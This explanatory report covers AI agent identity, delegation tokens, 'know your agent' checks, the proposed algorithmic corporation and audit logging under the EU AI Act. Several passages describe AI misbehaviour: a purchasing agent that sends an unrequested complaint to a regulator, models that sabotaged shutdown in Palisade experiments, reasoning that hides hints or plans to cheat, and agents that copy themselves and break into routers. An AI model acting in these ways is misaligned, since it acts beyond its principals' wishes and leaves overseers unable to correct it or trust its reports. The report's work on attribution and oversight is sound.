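| Authenticated delegation (South and co-authors) | 2025 | Research paper |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | 30 April 2026 | Individual draft, with an expiry date of 1 November 2026 |
| Transaction tokens for agents (Raut) | 22 May 2026 | Individual draft, with an expiry date of 23 November 2026 |
| Delegation chain (Liu and colleagues) | June 2026 | Individual draft, with an expiry date of 8 December 2026 |
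| Actor-signed proofs (McGuinness) | 4 July 2026 | Individual draft, with an expiry date of 5 January 2027 |

At a meeting of the IETF's OAuth working group on 1 June 2026, George Fletcher presented a count, made with Claude's help, of 32 drafts on AI agents from the previous six months, seven of which dealt with delegation. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), the chair said that the group's existing documents would take priority and that he wanted to see people willing to deploy the new drafts.

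The participants also disagreed about how much needs to change. Fletcher thought that "sub" and "act" could not represent agents well enough. Dick Hardt, who was promoting a different protocol, doubted that OAuth had the right foundation. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), whose employers include Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI, would rather apply and extend existing standards than define new protocols. In July the programme for the working group's sessions still included a talk on use cases and gaps in agent authorisation.

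The group's own draft on carrying a user's identity from one organisation to another, *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Parecki, Schwenkschuster and colleagues, 2026), was much further along. By May 2026 it had reached the IETF's Last Call, a late round of review, though one reviewer marked it "Not Ready". The draft helps the manager's identity reach the supplier but leaves others to define how a token should represent a chain of AI agents.

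In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, to gather views on a possible demonstration project. NIST asked how an organisation can link an AI agent's identity to a person's when that person has to approve a step, and how an agent might convey the intent behind its actions. It also asked about non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party can't credibly deny an act, and about "binding back to human authorization". Comments closed on 2 April 2026.

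Booth and colleagues would start with AI agents inside an organisation, because the organisation has more control over those agents and the systems they use. Their first effort would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, though later ones might include them. The packaging firm could therefore use the resulting guidance to manage its own agent, but the guidance would be less help to the supplier, which receives an order from software it has never dealt with. The supplier can learn little from an unknown server's valid signature until it knows who runs the server. Establishing that is a matter for registries and checks on the people behind an agent.

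### What a perfect token would show

If all of this works, the supplier receives a token that names the manager, identifies the purchasing agent as an AI agent and lists every handover, with a genuine signature for each. The supplier can be confident that the agent had permission to order boxes for her, but still can't tell whether she wanted this order.

One reason is that the authorisation server issues the token before the agent uses it, and often before the agent has chosen what to do. Permission to place orders covers sensible and foolish orders alike. McGuinness's signed proofs cover which system an agent may contact, but he explicitly leaves out consent to particular actions there.

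A narrower token would be better evidence, such as one that allows a single order for 20,000 boxes from a named supplier at a stated price. If the manager read those terms before approving the token, it would be almost as good evidence as her signature on the contract. But she would have to approve every purchase this way, and the firm presumably bought an AI agent to avoid that.

The agent's name in "act" doesn't prove that the agent made the choice, either. The manager might have dictated the supplier, quantity and price, and left the agent only to fill in the form. The token would be identical if the agent had compared six offers and chosen one without her. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, find a similar gap in existing audit records, which often capture separate events without consistently showing what the user intended.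 Distinguishing the two orders would require a record of the manager's instructions and the agent's steps.

The complaint to the regulator could pass every check as well. The agent's token for the firm's mail system would be genuine and unexpired, it would identify both the manager and the agent, and its scope would include sending email. An auditor who traced the letter back to a human authorisation would find only that the manager had clicked "always allow" months earlier.

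## What do "know your agent" checks establish?

When the packaging agent places its first order with the new supplier, the supplier may know nothing about the server that issued the agent's credentials. Banks face a similar problem with new customers, and "know your customer" (KYC) rules require them to find out who those customers are. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain in *How to Count AIs* that these rules tie transactions to identifiable people so that the authorities can detect money laundering and fraud.

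"Know your agent" (KYA) checks are modeled on the "know your customer" checks that banks run. A service uses them to learn which AI agent it is dealing with, whom the agent acts for, and what it is allowed to do. The comparison is limited because a bank customer has one body and usually one passport, while anyone with access to an AI agent's files can copy it in seconds.

### IDs for AI systems

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal of this kind. It proposes giving AI systems something like an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up that plane's maintenance and accident records. Each ID would have a unique string, called the identifier, and attributes, which are any useful facts linked to that string.

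The ID belongs to an instance, which is roughly one user's chat session. Two sessions with the same model can behave differently because the users gave different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three attributes: the developer's description of the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

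Those family links would help if, for example, a user told an AI agent to run a phone scam and it created sub-agents through several companies to make the calls. If the telephone company recorded each caller's ID, the police could follow the links back to the first agent and its user. But a user could break the chain by pasting the old conversation into a new session.

Chan and colleagues do not include the user's name among their suggested attributes. They think it may belong in an ID only when the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI system controls critical infrastructure. Their proposed IDs would therefore give more information about which system is acting than about whom it acts for.

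Before relying on an ID, a service needs to know that nobody altered it in transit, that the stated author issued it, and that it belongs to the AI instance presenting it. Digital signatures can help with all three, but they can't ensure that the author is honest or careful. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system.

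### Three newer schemes

KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) comes from Vouched, a company that sells identity checks. Vouched donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), a standards body, in March 2026, according to the foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*. In *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, Keisner and Hobbs, two of its designers, compare it to a power of attorney. A company handling a house sale can deal with an attorney it has never met because a notarised document names the owner, the attorney and the powers granted.

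Under KYA-OS, the AI agent presents an identifier tied to its own cryptographic key, a credential that identifies the user, and a delegation credential in which the user lists what the agent may do. But the scheme has three levels, and a service at level 1 can keep using older kinds of login identifier. Full checks of the delegation at the time of each request, and support for revoking it, start at level 2, so a service can use KYA-OS without either.

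Visa (2025) built its Trusted Agent Protocol to help shops admit genuine shopping agents and keep out malicious bots. The agent signs its requests, and the shop checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent can also send payment details and indicate whether the customer already has an account.

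A shop learns less about an agent's permissions from Visa's scheme than from KYA-OS. The signed request shows whether the agent is there to browse or pay. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, lists the customer's instructions to the agent among the things a shop may want to know, but the functions it then describes cover recognition, identity and payment. Lohe and Allen work at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and helped develop the protocol.

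Someone could register an AI agent, let it earn a good reputation and then secretly replace its model with a malicious one while keeping the same valid key. To address this, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a fingerprint of the model and another of its usual behaviour to the agent's cryptographic identity. A time-limited delegation would then tie the agent's acts to a human. A change in behaviour should expose a swapped model, though a replacement that behaves much like the original would presumably be harder to catch.

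| Scheme | Which agent? | For whom? | What may it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | One session of an AI system | Usually not shown | Not among the suggested attributes |
| KYA-OS | The holder of the agent's key | A user with an identity credential | Whatever the user's delegation lists |
| Visa | An agent in Visa's registry | Can be linked to a cardholder | Browse or pay |
| Ramil and colleagues | A key, a model and a pattern of behaviour | A responsible human | Whatever a time-limited delegation allows |

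"Which agent?" means something different in each row. A shop that recognises an approved shopping agent may know only which company's product it is dealing with, and thousands of customers may be using that product at once.

### One check, from registration to revocation

Suppose the new supplier sells through a website that Cloudflare protects, and the packaging firm pays by Visa card. This example combines the signature check that Lohe and Allen describe with a KYA-OS-style delegation credential.

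1. **Registration.** The agent's developer creates a pair of keys. The agent uses the private key to sign requests, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. Visa approves the agent and lists the public key in its directory.
2. **Delegation.** The purchasing manager proves who she is and issues a credential that lets the agent order packaging for up to $50,000 until the end of the year.
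3. **Request.** The agent signs its order. The signature comes with the time of signing, an expiry time, a string that the agent will never use again, and a tag for browsing or paying.
4. **Verification.** Cloudflare confirms that the signature is there, fetches the public key, and checks the times and the tag. It rejects the request if the single-use string has appeared before, since somebody may have copied an earlier order. It then rebuilds the signed text and tests the signature against the key. The supplier separately compares the order with the manager's delegation.
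5. **Revocation.** The firm changes software in October, so the manager revokes the delegation. The next supplier that checks its status refuses the old agent's order.

Revoking a credential stops an agent only at services that check for revocation, and it doesn't undo earlier orders. If the supplier skips the check and fills an order in November, it may still argue that the firm appeared to authorise the agent. But its reliance on the old credential looks less reasonable if it could have quickly discovered the revocation.

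### Who sells the checks, and who has to run them?

Vouched sells identity checks on both people and AI agents. Visa and Mastercard keep directories of the agents registered with them, and Cloudflare verifies agents for shops that use its network. American Express plans to build on the same signature method. All of these companies gain if shops come to expect KYA checks, so their claims about the need for these checks deserve some caution. Visa's announcement opens with a 4,700% rise in AI-driven traffic to American shopping sites, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the traffic was harmful.

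KYA-OS and the card schemes are voluntary. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act can require a company to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but Chan and colleagues point out that people may still not know which one. Arbel and colleagues treat a general duty to run KYA checks as one legislatures have yet to create. They would require AI agents to present credentials for economically significant acts, and would require businesses to verify those credentials, perhaps starting with finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

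They doubt that the market will produce enough checking without such a law, because some people harmed by AI agents, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, never chose whom to deal with. A money launderer also prefers that his agent not be identified, and a business that profits from serving him may prefer not to ask.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. It creates 17 copies of itself, consults a rival company's model and sends out small, cheap agents to survey nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the change.

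Thin identity ties an AI agent's act to a human principal. It would let the FBI find out whose agent approved the change and ask whether that person had been careless. *AICID* (2026) proposes a modest example, a register of AI systems that contribute to research, in which each record lists the underlying model and a human operator.

Thick identity distinguishes an AI agent from others as a lasting actor with its own goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need this too, because the human may be abroad, have no money or have had no practical way to prevent the harm. If a Walmart employee commits murder for his own reasons, the law punishes him instead of only holding Walmart liable. They argue that an AI agent that loses money or computing power when it breaks the law will likewise have a reason to obey, whether or not it has feelings.

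To deter, a penalty has to fall on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she can do as she likes. If each twin is satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants, punishing one still doesn't deter them, because the other carries on. The law should treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

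With AI agents, it is much harder to draw these boundaries, for six reasons:

- One agent can create a swarm of copies that work on the same job.
- Models from different companies can work together so closely that they act as a unit.
- A developer can replace an agent's model, instructions and memory piece by piece.
- Some instances last for seconds and others for years.
- A copy may inherit all or only part of the original's memory, so two copies can have equal claims to be the original.
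- Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its model, and two agents that behave alike may have different goals.

It isn't clear that a model treats its copies as separate from itself. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which some AI models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. These models resisted more when their instructions said the computer held their only copy. Perhaps they treated the existence of other copies as a form of survival, but a reaction to one sentence in a prompt is weak evidence of any lasting goal.

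### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners must disclose who they are, and a sale of the A-corp takes effect only once it is publicly recorded.

The A-corp acts through a digital certificate. An AI manager holds the master key and can issue limited permissions to other AIs, for instance to read files but spend nothing, or to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier can confirm each permission in a public registry. An act is legally the A-corp's if and only if it is done under the certificate, and the A-corp can't later argue that a subordinate AI exceeded its instructions.

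Suppose the packaging firm's owners put $100,000 into an A-corp that does the purchasing, and one of its AIs signs the complaint to the regulator with the A-corp's certificate. The old supplier can now sue the A-corp, even though no human chose or authorised the complaint. The supplier might recover the $100,000, but the owners would normally lose no more than that. A court could reach their other assets if they had underfunded the A-corp or used it to hide a fraud, and limited liability would not protect them if they had ordered the complaint themselves.

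Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They also argue that making an owner pay for harm she couldn't have prevented doesn't deter anything. They would accept wider liability if experience showed a need for it. The old supplier is worse off under the limit than under any rule that makes the whole firm pay.

### Would scarce resources produce stable goals?

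The certificate establishes thin identity if the registered owner is the real one. The more ambitious argument, for thick identity, is that AI agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and under the proposal they would get these through A-corps. An AI manager that gave broad permissions to an AI with different goals could lose everything, so it would share control only with AIs it trusted to have the same goals.

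For example, one AI in an A-corp might have to book a flight to Istanbul while another wants to send the same traveller to Copenhagen. The first AI, which holds the key, might let the second find a taxi to the airport, but it would be foolish to hand over the travel budget. Managers will sometimes misjudge whom to trust, and their A-corps will then waste money and fail. Over time, the surviving A-corps should be those that pursue coherent goals, and the law can penalize them without counting the AIs inside.

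Arbel and colleagues answer three objections:

- **AIs don't want or fear anything.** They reply that the argument needs only behaviour. An agent that adjusts its plans when a tool becomes expensive can adjust them when lawbreaking does.
- **A dangerous AI could behave well until it had enough wealth to turn on people.** They reply that an AI will seek resources anyway, and that the law can watch and seize what an A-corp holds. Other A-corps that profit from legal order would also have reason to oppose a rogue one.
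- **A-corps could come to control much of the economy.** They reply that the gains from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that governments can tax A-corps, license them or keep them out of critical sectors.

The first reply is fairly convincing for an agent that learns about a penalty and plans far enough ahead for the penalty to affect its choices. The second depends on the authorities noticing in time. The third relies on voters and governments keeping power over entities that may by then be very rich.

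Another problem with the proposal is that a break-in could go unsigned, even if investigators find signed acts leading up to it. An A-corp signs contracts and payments because the other side requires a certificate, but a computer under attack doesn't require one. In the opening story, the agents entered default passwords on nearby routers, and no router would have required a certificate first.

If two copies of one model share goals and each runs an A-corp, one can take the risks and go bankrupt while the other keeps its money. The registry would list two agents, although they are one by Arbel and colleagues' own test. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage AIs from creating an A-corp for every instance, but creating two would still be affordable.

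It is also uncertain how far the resources belong to the AIs. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner who dislikes how the AIs spend the money could take it out as dividends and close the A-corp. They think the owner of a profitable A-corp might let its AIs spend some money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. If she doesn't, the A-corp will probably pursue her goals more than theirs. It would then work much like an ordinary company staffed by AIs, which would help establish thin identity but do little to establish thick identity.

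An A-corp with coherent goals can still do harm. If a single illegal act would achieve its goal at once, the threat of losing its assets afterwards won't deter it. Competition between A-corps also takes time to remove the badly run ones, and people will bear the losses they cause until then.

### Three hard cases

A hobbyist might run an AI agent at home on an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to use. No company sits between her and the internet to issue an ID. She can create her own key, but its signatures show only that the same key signed several messages. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost.

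A shop can refuse an agent unless a trusted body vouches for its user. Chan and colleagues worry that some people would then have to use a large provider or go without access. They suggest a free automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Such a service would keep access open, but it would not tie an agent to a person unless it also checked the user's identity. Many places online require no ID. In February 2026, a coding agent that nobody could trace to a named owner at the time needed only a blog to attack a software maintainer.

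A different problem arises when an agent switches between providers. Suppose the packaging agent uses one company's model in the morning and another company's cheaper model in the afternoon. If the firm holds the key, the agent passes the check with either model, and the supplier still knows whom to bill. But in the afternoon, the supplier may trust the agent because of a record that the morning model earned. Chan and colleagues would change part of the identifier whenever the model changed. This would keep each model's record separate, but it would also split the history of what the supplier sees as one purchasing agent.

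The hardest case for thin identity is the owner who only lends a name. A man might take $500 to register as the owner of an AI agent that somebody else controls. His passport is real, his signature is valid, and every check passes. Chan and colleagues accept that people could lend IDs, but expect some reluctance because the borrower could ruin the lender's reputation. However, a man who never plans to use an AI agent himself has little reputation to lose.

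Disclosure rules help only if somebody checks who really owns and controls the agent. Arbel and colleagues cite as a precedent the American law requiring companies to report their real owners, but note that companies created in the United States are currently exempt. If someone runs an agent under a borrowed name and it causes harm, the victim will find the person who lent the name, who may have no money and can't explain what happened. That person is responsible for lending the name, and perhaps for more, but didn't set the agent's goal or choose its steps.

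### Privacy and anonymous speech

Checking who really owns an agent reduces privacy for honest users too, because it means collecting more information about them. Chan and colleagues warn that even if an ID contains no name, the times and details of an agent's activity may be enough to identify its user, and that services could follow an ID from site to site as they do with cookies. If a deployer keeps a list matching IDs to accounts, hackers could steal it or a government could force the deployer to hand it over. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers might use IDs to single out particular agents and their users.

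Arbel and colleagues propose a system in which the other party would normally see only the A-corp's credential, but investigators could find out who was behind it. They compare this to a card payment, where the shop sees a valid card and the bank knows whose it is. The system would hide a buyer's identity from the shop but not from the registry or the state.

The problem is worse for speech. Chan and colleagues see IDs as most useful where an AI agent moves large sums or contacts people, and contacting people includes much ordinary speech. Suppose an employee of the old packaging supplier uses an AI agent to tell the regulator anonymously that the recycling figures are false. A rule that every such message be traceable to a registered human might stop her from sending it. She wrote the message and chose to send it, so the agent does not hide anyone's choice by leaving out her name.

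There is a reasonable case for requiring an ID when an agent tries to spend $50,000 but not when it posts an opinion. Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials and would still let agents without IDs use services. That allows anonymous speech but also anonymous harassment by AI agents, and a KYA check can't distinguish the two.

### What a passed check proves

If the packaging order passes the new supplier's full KYA check, the supplier has good evidence that a registered agent's key signed the order, that the firm had given the agent permission, and that the permission covered an order of that size and was still in force. The firm would struggle to deny that it had authorised the purchase, and the supplier would know whom to sue if the firm never paid for the boxes.

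A check could have stopped the complaint about the old supplier if the manager's delegation had covered only messages to suppliers and the regulator's system had checked it. A delegation covering all email would have let the letter through. The regulator would still have known that the firm's AI agent sent it, which an ordinary email from the firm's account would not reveal, and could have asked whether any person had decided to complain.

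Suppose a manager with a grudge against an old supplier dictates a complaint, has her AI agent send it, and tells the regulator that the software did it. The agent's credentials, like a delegation token, can't disprove her claim, but a record of her instruction can, if anybody kept one.

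## What must be logged to tell an agent's decision from a person's?

A record of instructions can expose a manager's false claim and protect a manager who truthfully says she never asked for the letter. The EU's AI Act requires detailed logging for some AI systems, but mainly to monitor risky systems, not to settle who chose an act.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The duties cover only high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in fields listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure, and systems built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties would probably cover an AI agent that shortlists job applicants but not one that buys boxes, so the packaging firm could keep no log without breaching them.

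The duties also do not apply yet. They would have started on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published that July, postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products.

Four articles matter here. In the table, "provider" means roughly the developer, or whoever puts the system on the market under its own name.

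| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Must the log show who chose an act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | No |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | No |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | No |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | No |

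According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logged events must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, follow its performance after sale, and monitor its operation. The article comes closest to requiring a record of human decisions in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Only for these systems must the log identify the people who verified the results.

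The European Commission's *Article 26* requires human overseers to have the competence, training, authority and support to do the job, but it doesn't require a log of whether they looked at a particular step.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI systems work together. It proposes also recording when authority passes between them, when a person exercised oversight, and who owned the final decision. These records would be useful, but Article 12 may not require them. It requires "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose, and a provider could reasonably argue that logs of tool calls and errors provide it.

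Since 2018, the EU's rules on reporting securities trades (Delegated Regulation 2017/590) have required an investment firm to identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision when the firm trades for itself or has discretion over a client's money. The report has a separate field for the person or algorithm that executed the trade. If an AI agent picked the shares, the firm would presumably have to report it as the algorithm. But the firm fills in both fields itself, so the report is only as reliable as the firm's records.

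### SARC's six fields

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes a log for AI agents that separates planning from execution. SARC is a design for regulated work in which software checks an agent's actions against declared rules while the agent runs. Each log entry contains the action, the situation before and after it, and an "attribution tuple", which is a fixed list of six items. For the packaging agent's complaint to the regulator, the list might look like this:

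| Field | What it holds | Value for the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Call chain | The principal who started the work, followed by each agent it passed through | Manager, purchasing agent |
| Planner | The agent that selected the action | Purchasing agent |
| Executor | The agent that called the tool | Purchasing agent |
| Tool | The tool it called | Email |
| Authority | What everyone in the call chain had permission to do at that moment | Send email from the firm's account |
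| Constraints checked | The rules that the software tested, with the results | Attachment size: passed |

The planner and the executor can differ. If the purchasing agent decides to book a lorry and passes the job to the freight broker's agent, the log entry names the purchasing agent as planner and the broker's agent as executor. If the purchasing agent asked only for delivery dates and the broker's agent booked the lorry anyway, the entry would name the broker's agent as both. A delegation token can't distinguish these two cases.

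SARC works out the authority field by taking the overlap of everybody's permissions. Suppose the manager may approve purchases up to $100,000, the purchasing agent up to $50,000 and a third agent up to $80,000. The third agent then acts with authority for $50,000, whatever its own login would allow. In symbols, if p₀ is the manager and p₁ to pₖ are the agents in order, the authority at step k is

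authority(p₀) ∩ authority(p₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(pₖ)

where ∩ means "only what both allow". Adding an agent to the chain can narrow the authority but never widen it.

The six fields still don't show who thought of the complaint. The manager comes first in the call chain because she started the work, whether or not she asked for this letter. The planner field names an agent by definition, so if she had dictated the letter, the purchasing agent might still appear there for turning her words into an email. The constraints field covers only rules written beforehand, so if the firm had no rule about regulators, every check would pass.

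Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task and measured how often forbidden purchases went through. The test did not measure whether a reader of the log could tell who had chosen them. But the paper warns against shortening the records of subordinate agents to "the agent decided X", because the log would then no longer show whether a decision was delegated or autonomous. Besanson argues that this difference determines whether human oversight under Article 14 has worked.

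### Scoring a log of ten actions

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer two measures of how well a log can be used to trace responsibility. Both use the chain from whoever executed an action back to the principal.

- **Attribution completeness** is the share of relevant actions for which the log recovers the whole chain.
- **Attribution chain depth** is the average number of links recovered per action, counting back from the executor and stopping at the first gap.

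Here is an invented log of ten actions from the packaging job. Six have a true chain of two links (purchasing agent, manager), and four have a true chain of three (delivery agent, purchasing agent, manager).

| Actions | True links in each | Who appears in the log | Links recovered in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5: read files, request quotes, search prices, sign the contract, order boxes | 2 | Purchasing agent, manager | 2 |
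| 6: send the complaint | 2 | "Purchasing department" | 0 |
| 7–8: ask for delivery dates, book a lorry | 3 | Delivery agent, purchasing agent, manager | 3 |
| 9: change the delivery address | 3 | Delivery agent, manager | 1 |
| 10: pay a freight deposit | 3 | Delivery agent | 1 |

The log recovers the whole chain for seven of the ten actions (1 to 5, 7 and 8), so attribution completeness is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. It recovers 18 links in total: 10 for actions 1 to 5, none for action 6 (the complaint), 6 for actions 7 and 8, and 2 for actions 9 and 10. Chain depth is therefore 18 ÷ 10 = 1.8. The true chains contain 24 links, so a perfect log would score 1.0 for completeness and 2.4 for depth.

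Action 9 scores only one link, even though the log names the manager, because the log omits the purchasing agent between her and the delivery agent. Under the same rule, a log that shows only the user scores zero for that action. Impersonation tokens tend to produce such logs. The measures therefore give low scores to logs that name a person but omit the agent.

If the firm corrected the entry for the complaint to show the purchasing agent and the manager, completeness would rise to 0.8 and depth to 2.0. But the scores would be the same if the manager had dictated the letter. A complete chain shows whose authority the agent was using, but it is little help in working out whose idea the act was.

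An auditor also needs the true chains to calculate either score. A developer can supply them in a staged test, but after a real incident people often dispute the chain. Even good logging software can fall short on a staged test. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a tool some of them helped build, captures the immediate executor and the session but only part of the chain behind them.

### Acts chosen under a standing permission

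An AI agent that keeps its memory and goes on working after a task ends may act without a new request. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that the use of the user's credential then isn't enough to show that the user authorised a particular action. The record should link the user's delegation, the agent's identity and current authority, the action the agent selected, the model or tool it used, and the effect on the outside world. The agent must not be able to erase this record. Shkolnikov doesn't ask for it to include the model's private reasoning.

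The log should quote each permission the manager gave, because the wording shows how much she had already decided. Her permission to reorder settled nearly everything about the next order of boxes, but her permission to use email settled almost nothing about the letter. If the log records both as "standing permission", a reader can't see that difference.

An agent's memory can obscure where an idea came from. Suppose the agent saved a note in June that the old supplier's recycled-content figures didn't match, then found the note in November and wrote the complaint letter. November's log would show the letter with no apparent cause. The log needs to link the letter to the note, and the note to whoever wrote it, because an employee could have put it there for the agent to find. Shkolnikov also warns that an attacker who alters an agent's stored information may influence its behaviour long afterwards.

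Nobody has yet tried this proposal on a working AI agent. Shkolnikov's experiments use a tiny program that steers a simulated microbe, and the paper lists loss of attribution among the risks they did not test.

### Two entries for one letter

A firm could record the complaint like this:

```
24 Nov 2026 14:32  Letter to regulator
                  Sent by the purchasing department
```

The entry correctly records that the letter came from the purchasing department's email account, but it doesn't show whether a person or software sent the letter, who wrote it or whether anyone approved it. If company policy required a manager to approve letters to authorities, an auditor couldn't tell whether the firm had complied. Nian and colleagues call a policy "undecidable" when the log lacks a field needed to check it, and adding more entries without that field doesn't help.

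A more useful entry combines SARC's fields with the manager's instruction and the events leading up to the letter:

```
{
  "time": "2026-11-24T14:32:05Z",
  "action": "email to complaints@regulator.example",
  "call_chain": ["manager@firm.example", "purchasing-agent"],
  "planner": "purchasing-agent",
  "executor": "purchasing-agent",
  "tool": "send_email",
  "authority": "'always allow' for email, granted 3 March 2026",
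  "constraints_checked": ["attachment size: passed"],
  "instruction": "Cut packaging costs by 10%",
  "instruction_given": "manager@firm.example, 09:02",
  "human_input_since_instruction": "none",
  "approval_for_this_email": "not requested",
  "text_source": "model output",
  "files_read": ["old-supplier/recycled-content.xlsx"]
}
```

A reader can tell from this entry that the agent decided to write the letter. The manager asked for a saving at 9:02, and nobody gave the agent further input before it wrote to the regulator five and a half hours later. The agent had read the supplier's figures, the model produced the text, and no one had a chance to approve the letter. If the manager had dictated the complaint, the entry would include her request as the instruction or as later input.

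The log deliberately omits a "chosen by" field because somebody would have to decide what to put in it, and the firm might have an interest in the answer. Ordinary software can copy most of the other fields from events as they happen, without judging whose choice it was.

The weakest part of the entry is the word "none". Nian and colleagues point out that a log may not show whether something didn't happen or just wasn't recorded. They suggest that explicitly marking the start and end of each phase might help. But the manager might still have sent an instruction through a phone app that the log doesn't cover. "None" is good evidence only if the firm logs every channel through which the agent can receive instructions.

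If the agent had asked for approval, the log would need the exact request she saw, because her responsibility for the letter depends on what it showed her. The time between the request and her click would also help. An approval after half a second is strong evidence that she didn't read the draft, but a two-minute delay may only mean that she was doing something else.

### Why reasons are harder to record than acts

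The longer entry is fairly good evidence that the agent chose to complain, but it doesn't show why. The reason matters for judging whether the complaint served the manager's goal, for instance by getting the firm out of the old contract without a termination fee.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator will naturally look there first. But this text may leave out what influenced the model or give a different reason. Suppose the packaging agent wrote that a complaint might let the firm leave the contract without paying the fee. That may be only part of why it acted, or not the reason at all.

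In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to the questions they gave to reasoning models, and the models often used a hint to reach their answer without mentioning it in their written reasoning. OpenAI researchers found the same year that penalising a model for writing about its plans to cheat could teach it to leave those plans out while it went on cheating. Other work from 2025 found that written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps, but a short letter to a regulator probably isn't that hard. Some developers also give customers only a summary of the reasoning, so a deployer's log may not contain the original text.

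The log should still include the agent's written reasoning, but that reasoning should count for more when the agent's actions support it. The agent's explanation about the fee is more believable if it opened the old contract at the termination clause just before drafting the complaint, and doubtful if it never opened the contract.

Investigators could also rerun the agent many times, with and without the termination fee in the contract. If it complained far more often with the fee, that would be better evidence of the fee's influence than anything the model wrote. This test is possible only if the log identifies the model version and preserves the instructions and files, and if the developer still offers that version.

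This uncertainty does not affect the simpler finding that the manager did not ask for the letter, because that finding depends on her recorded instructions and not on the model's explanation of its own behavior.

### Who keeps the log?

The deployer usually holds the log, and the log may be the best evidence against the deployer. A firm that expects to look careless has a reason to delete or alter entries, or never record them.

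Even an honest firm may no longer have the log when somebody needs it. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If those rules covered the packaging agent and six months counted as suitable, the firm could delete its record of the November letter in late May. The old supplier might first learn about the letter a year later, when the regulator closes its investigation.

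Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering on four levels:

- **Level 0:** anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed.
- **Level 1:** nobody can delete or reorder entries, but nothing cryptographic ties each entry to the rest.
- **Level 2:** each entry is linked to the one before by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so changing one entry breaks the links after it.
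- **Level 3:** entries also carry digital signatures, which outsiders can check without relying on the original system.

The highest level adds little delay. Aegis, which checks each tool call and signs the record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call in a test of 1,000 calls, while a language model may take seconds to respond. But the figure comes from the tool's own developers and covers only one system.

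Signatures don't protect a log from a dishonest record-keeper. A packaging firm that holds its own signing key could rebuild the log and sign it again, or delete it. Sending each day's latest hash to an outside body would expose a rebuilt log, because the hashes would no longer match. Signing an old log after a dispute begins is much less useful, because nobody can prove that the log was intact before then.

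Several companies may each hold part of the evidence. The packaging firm has the manager's instructions, the freight broker has the delivery agent's actions, and the developer may have the model's full output. Combining these partial logs into one account that all sides can trust is an open problem, according to Nian and colleagues.

If the logs are gone, the text may help a little. Some of the same researchers developed a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's writing. After they removed all the agents' names, it still scored 21% to 24% on agent-level attribution, while the methods they compared it with scored at most 4%. But even a perfect version would show only which agent wrote the complaint, not whether the manager had told it to.

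### What full logging costs

Answering every question about an agent's choice would require a log of everything the agent read. For the packaging agent, that would include prices, contracts, employees' emails and the names of people at other firms who never agreed to any recording. The log would also track the manager in detail, including how long she looked at each request. A thief might get more information from the log than from any single system the agent used.

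EU data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need, which conflicts with keeping everything in case of a dispute. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, redacting, encrypting, and storing hashes instead of full documents. They acknowledge they haven't shown which of these methods would leave a log good enough for an audit.

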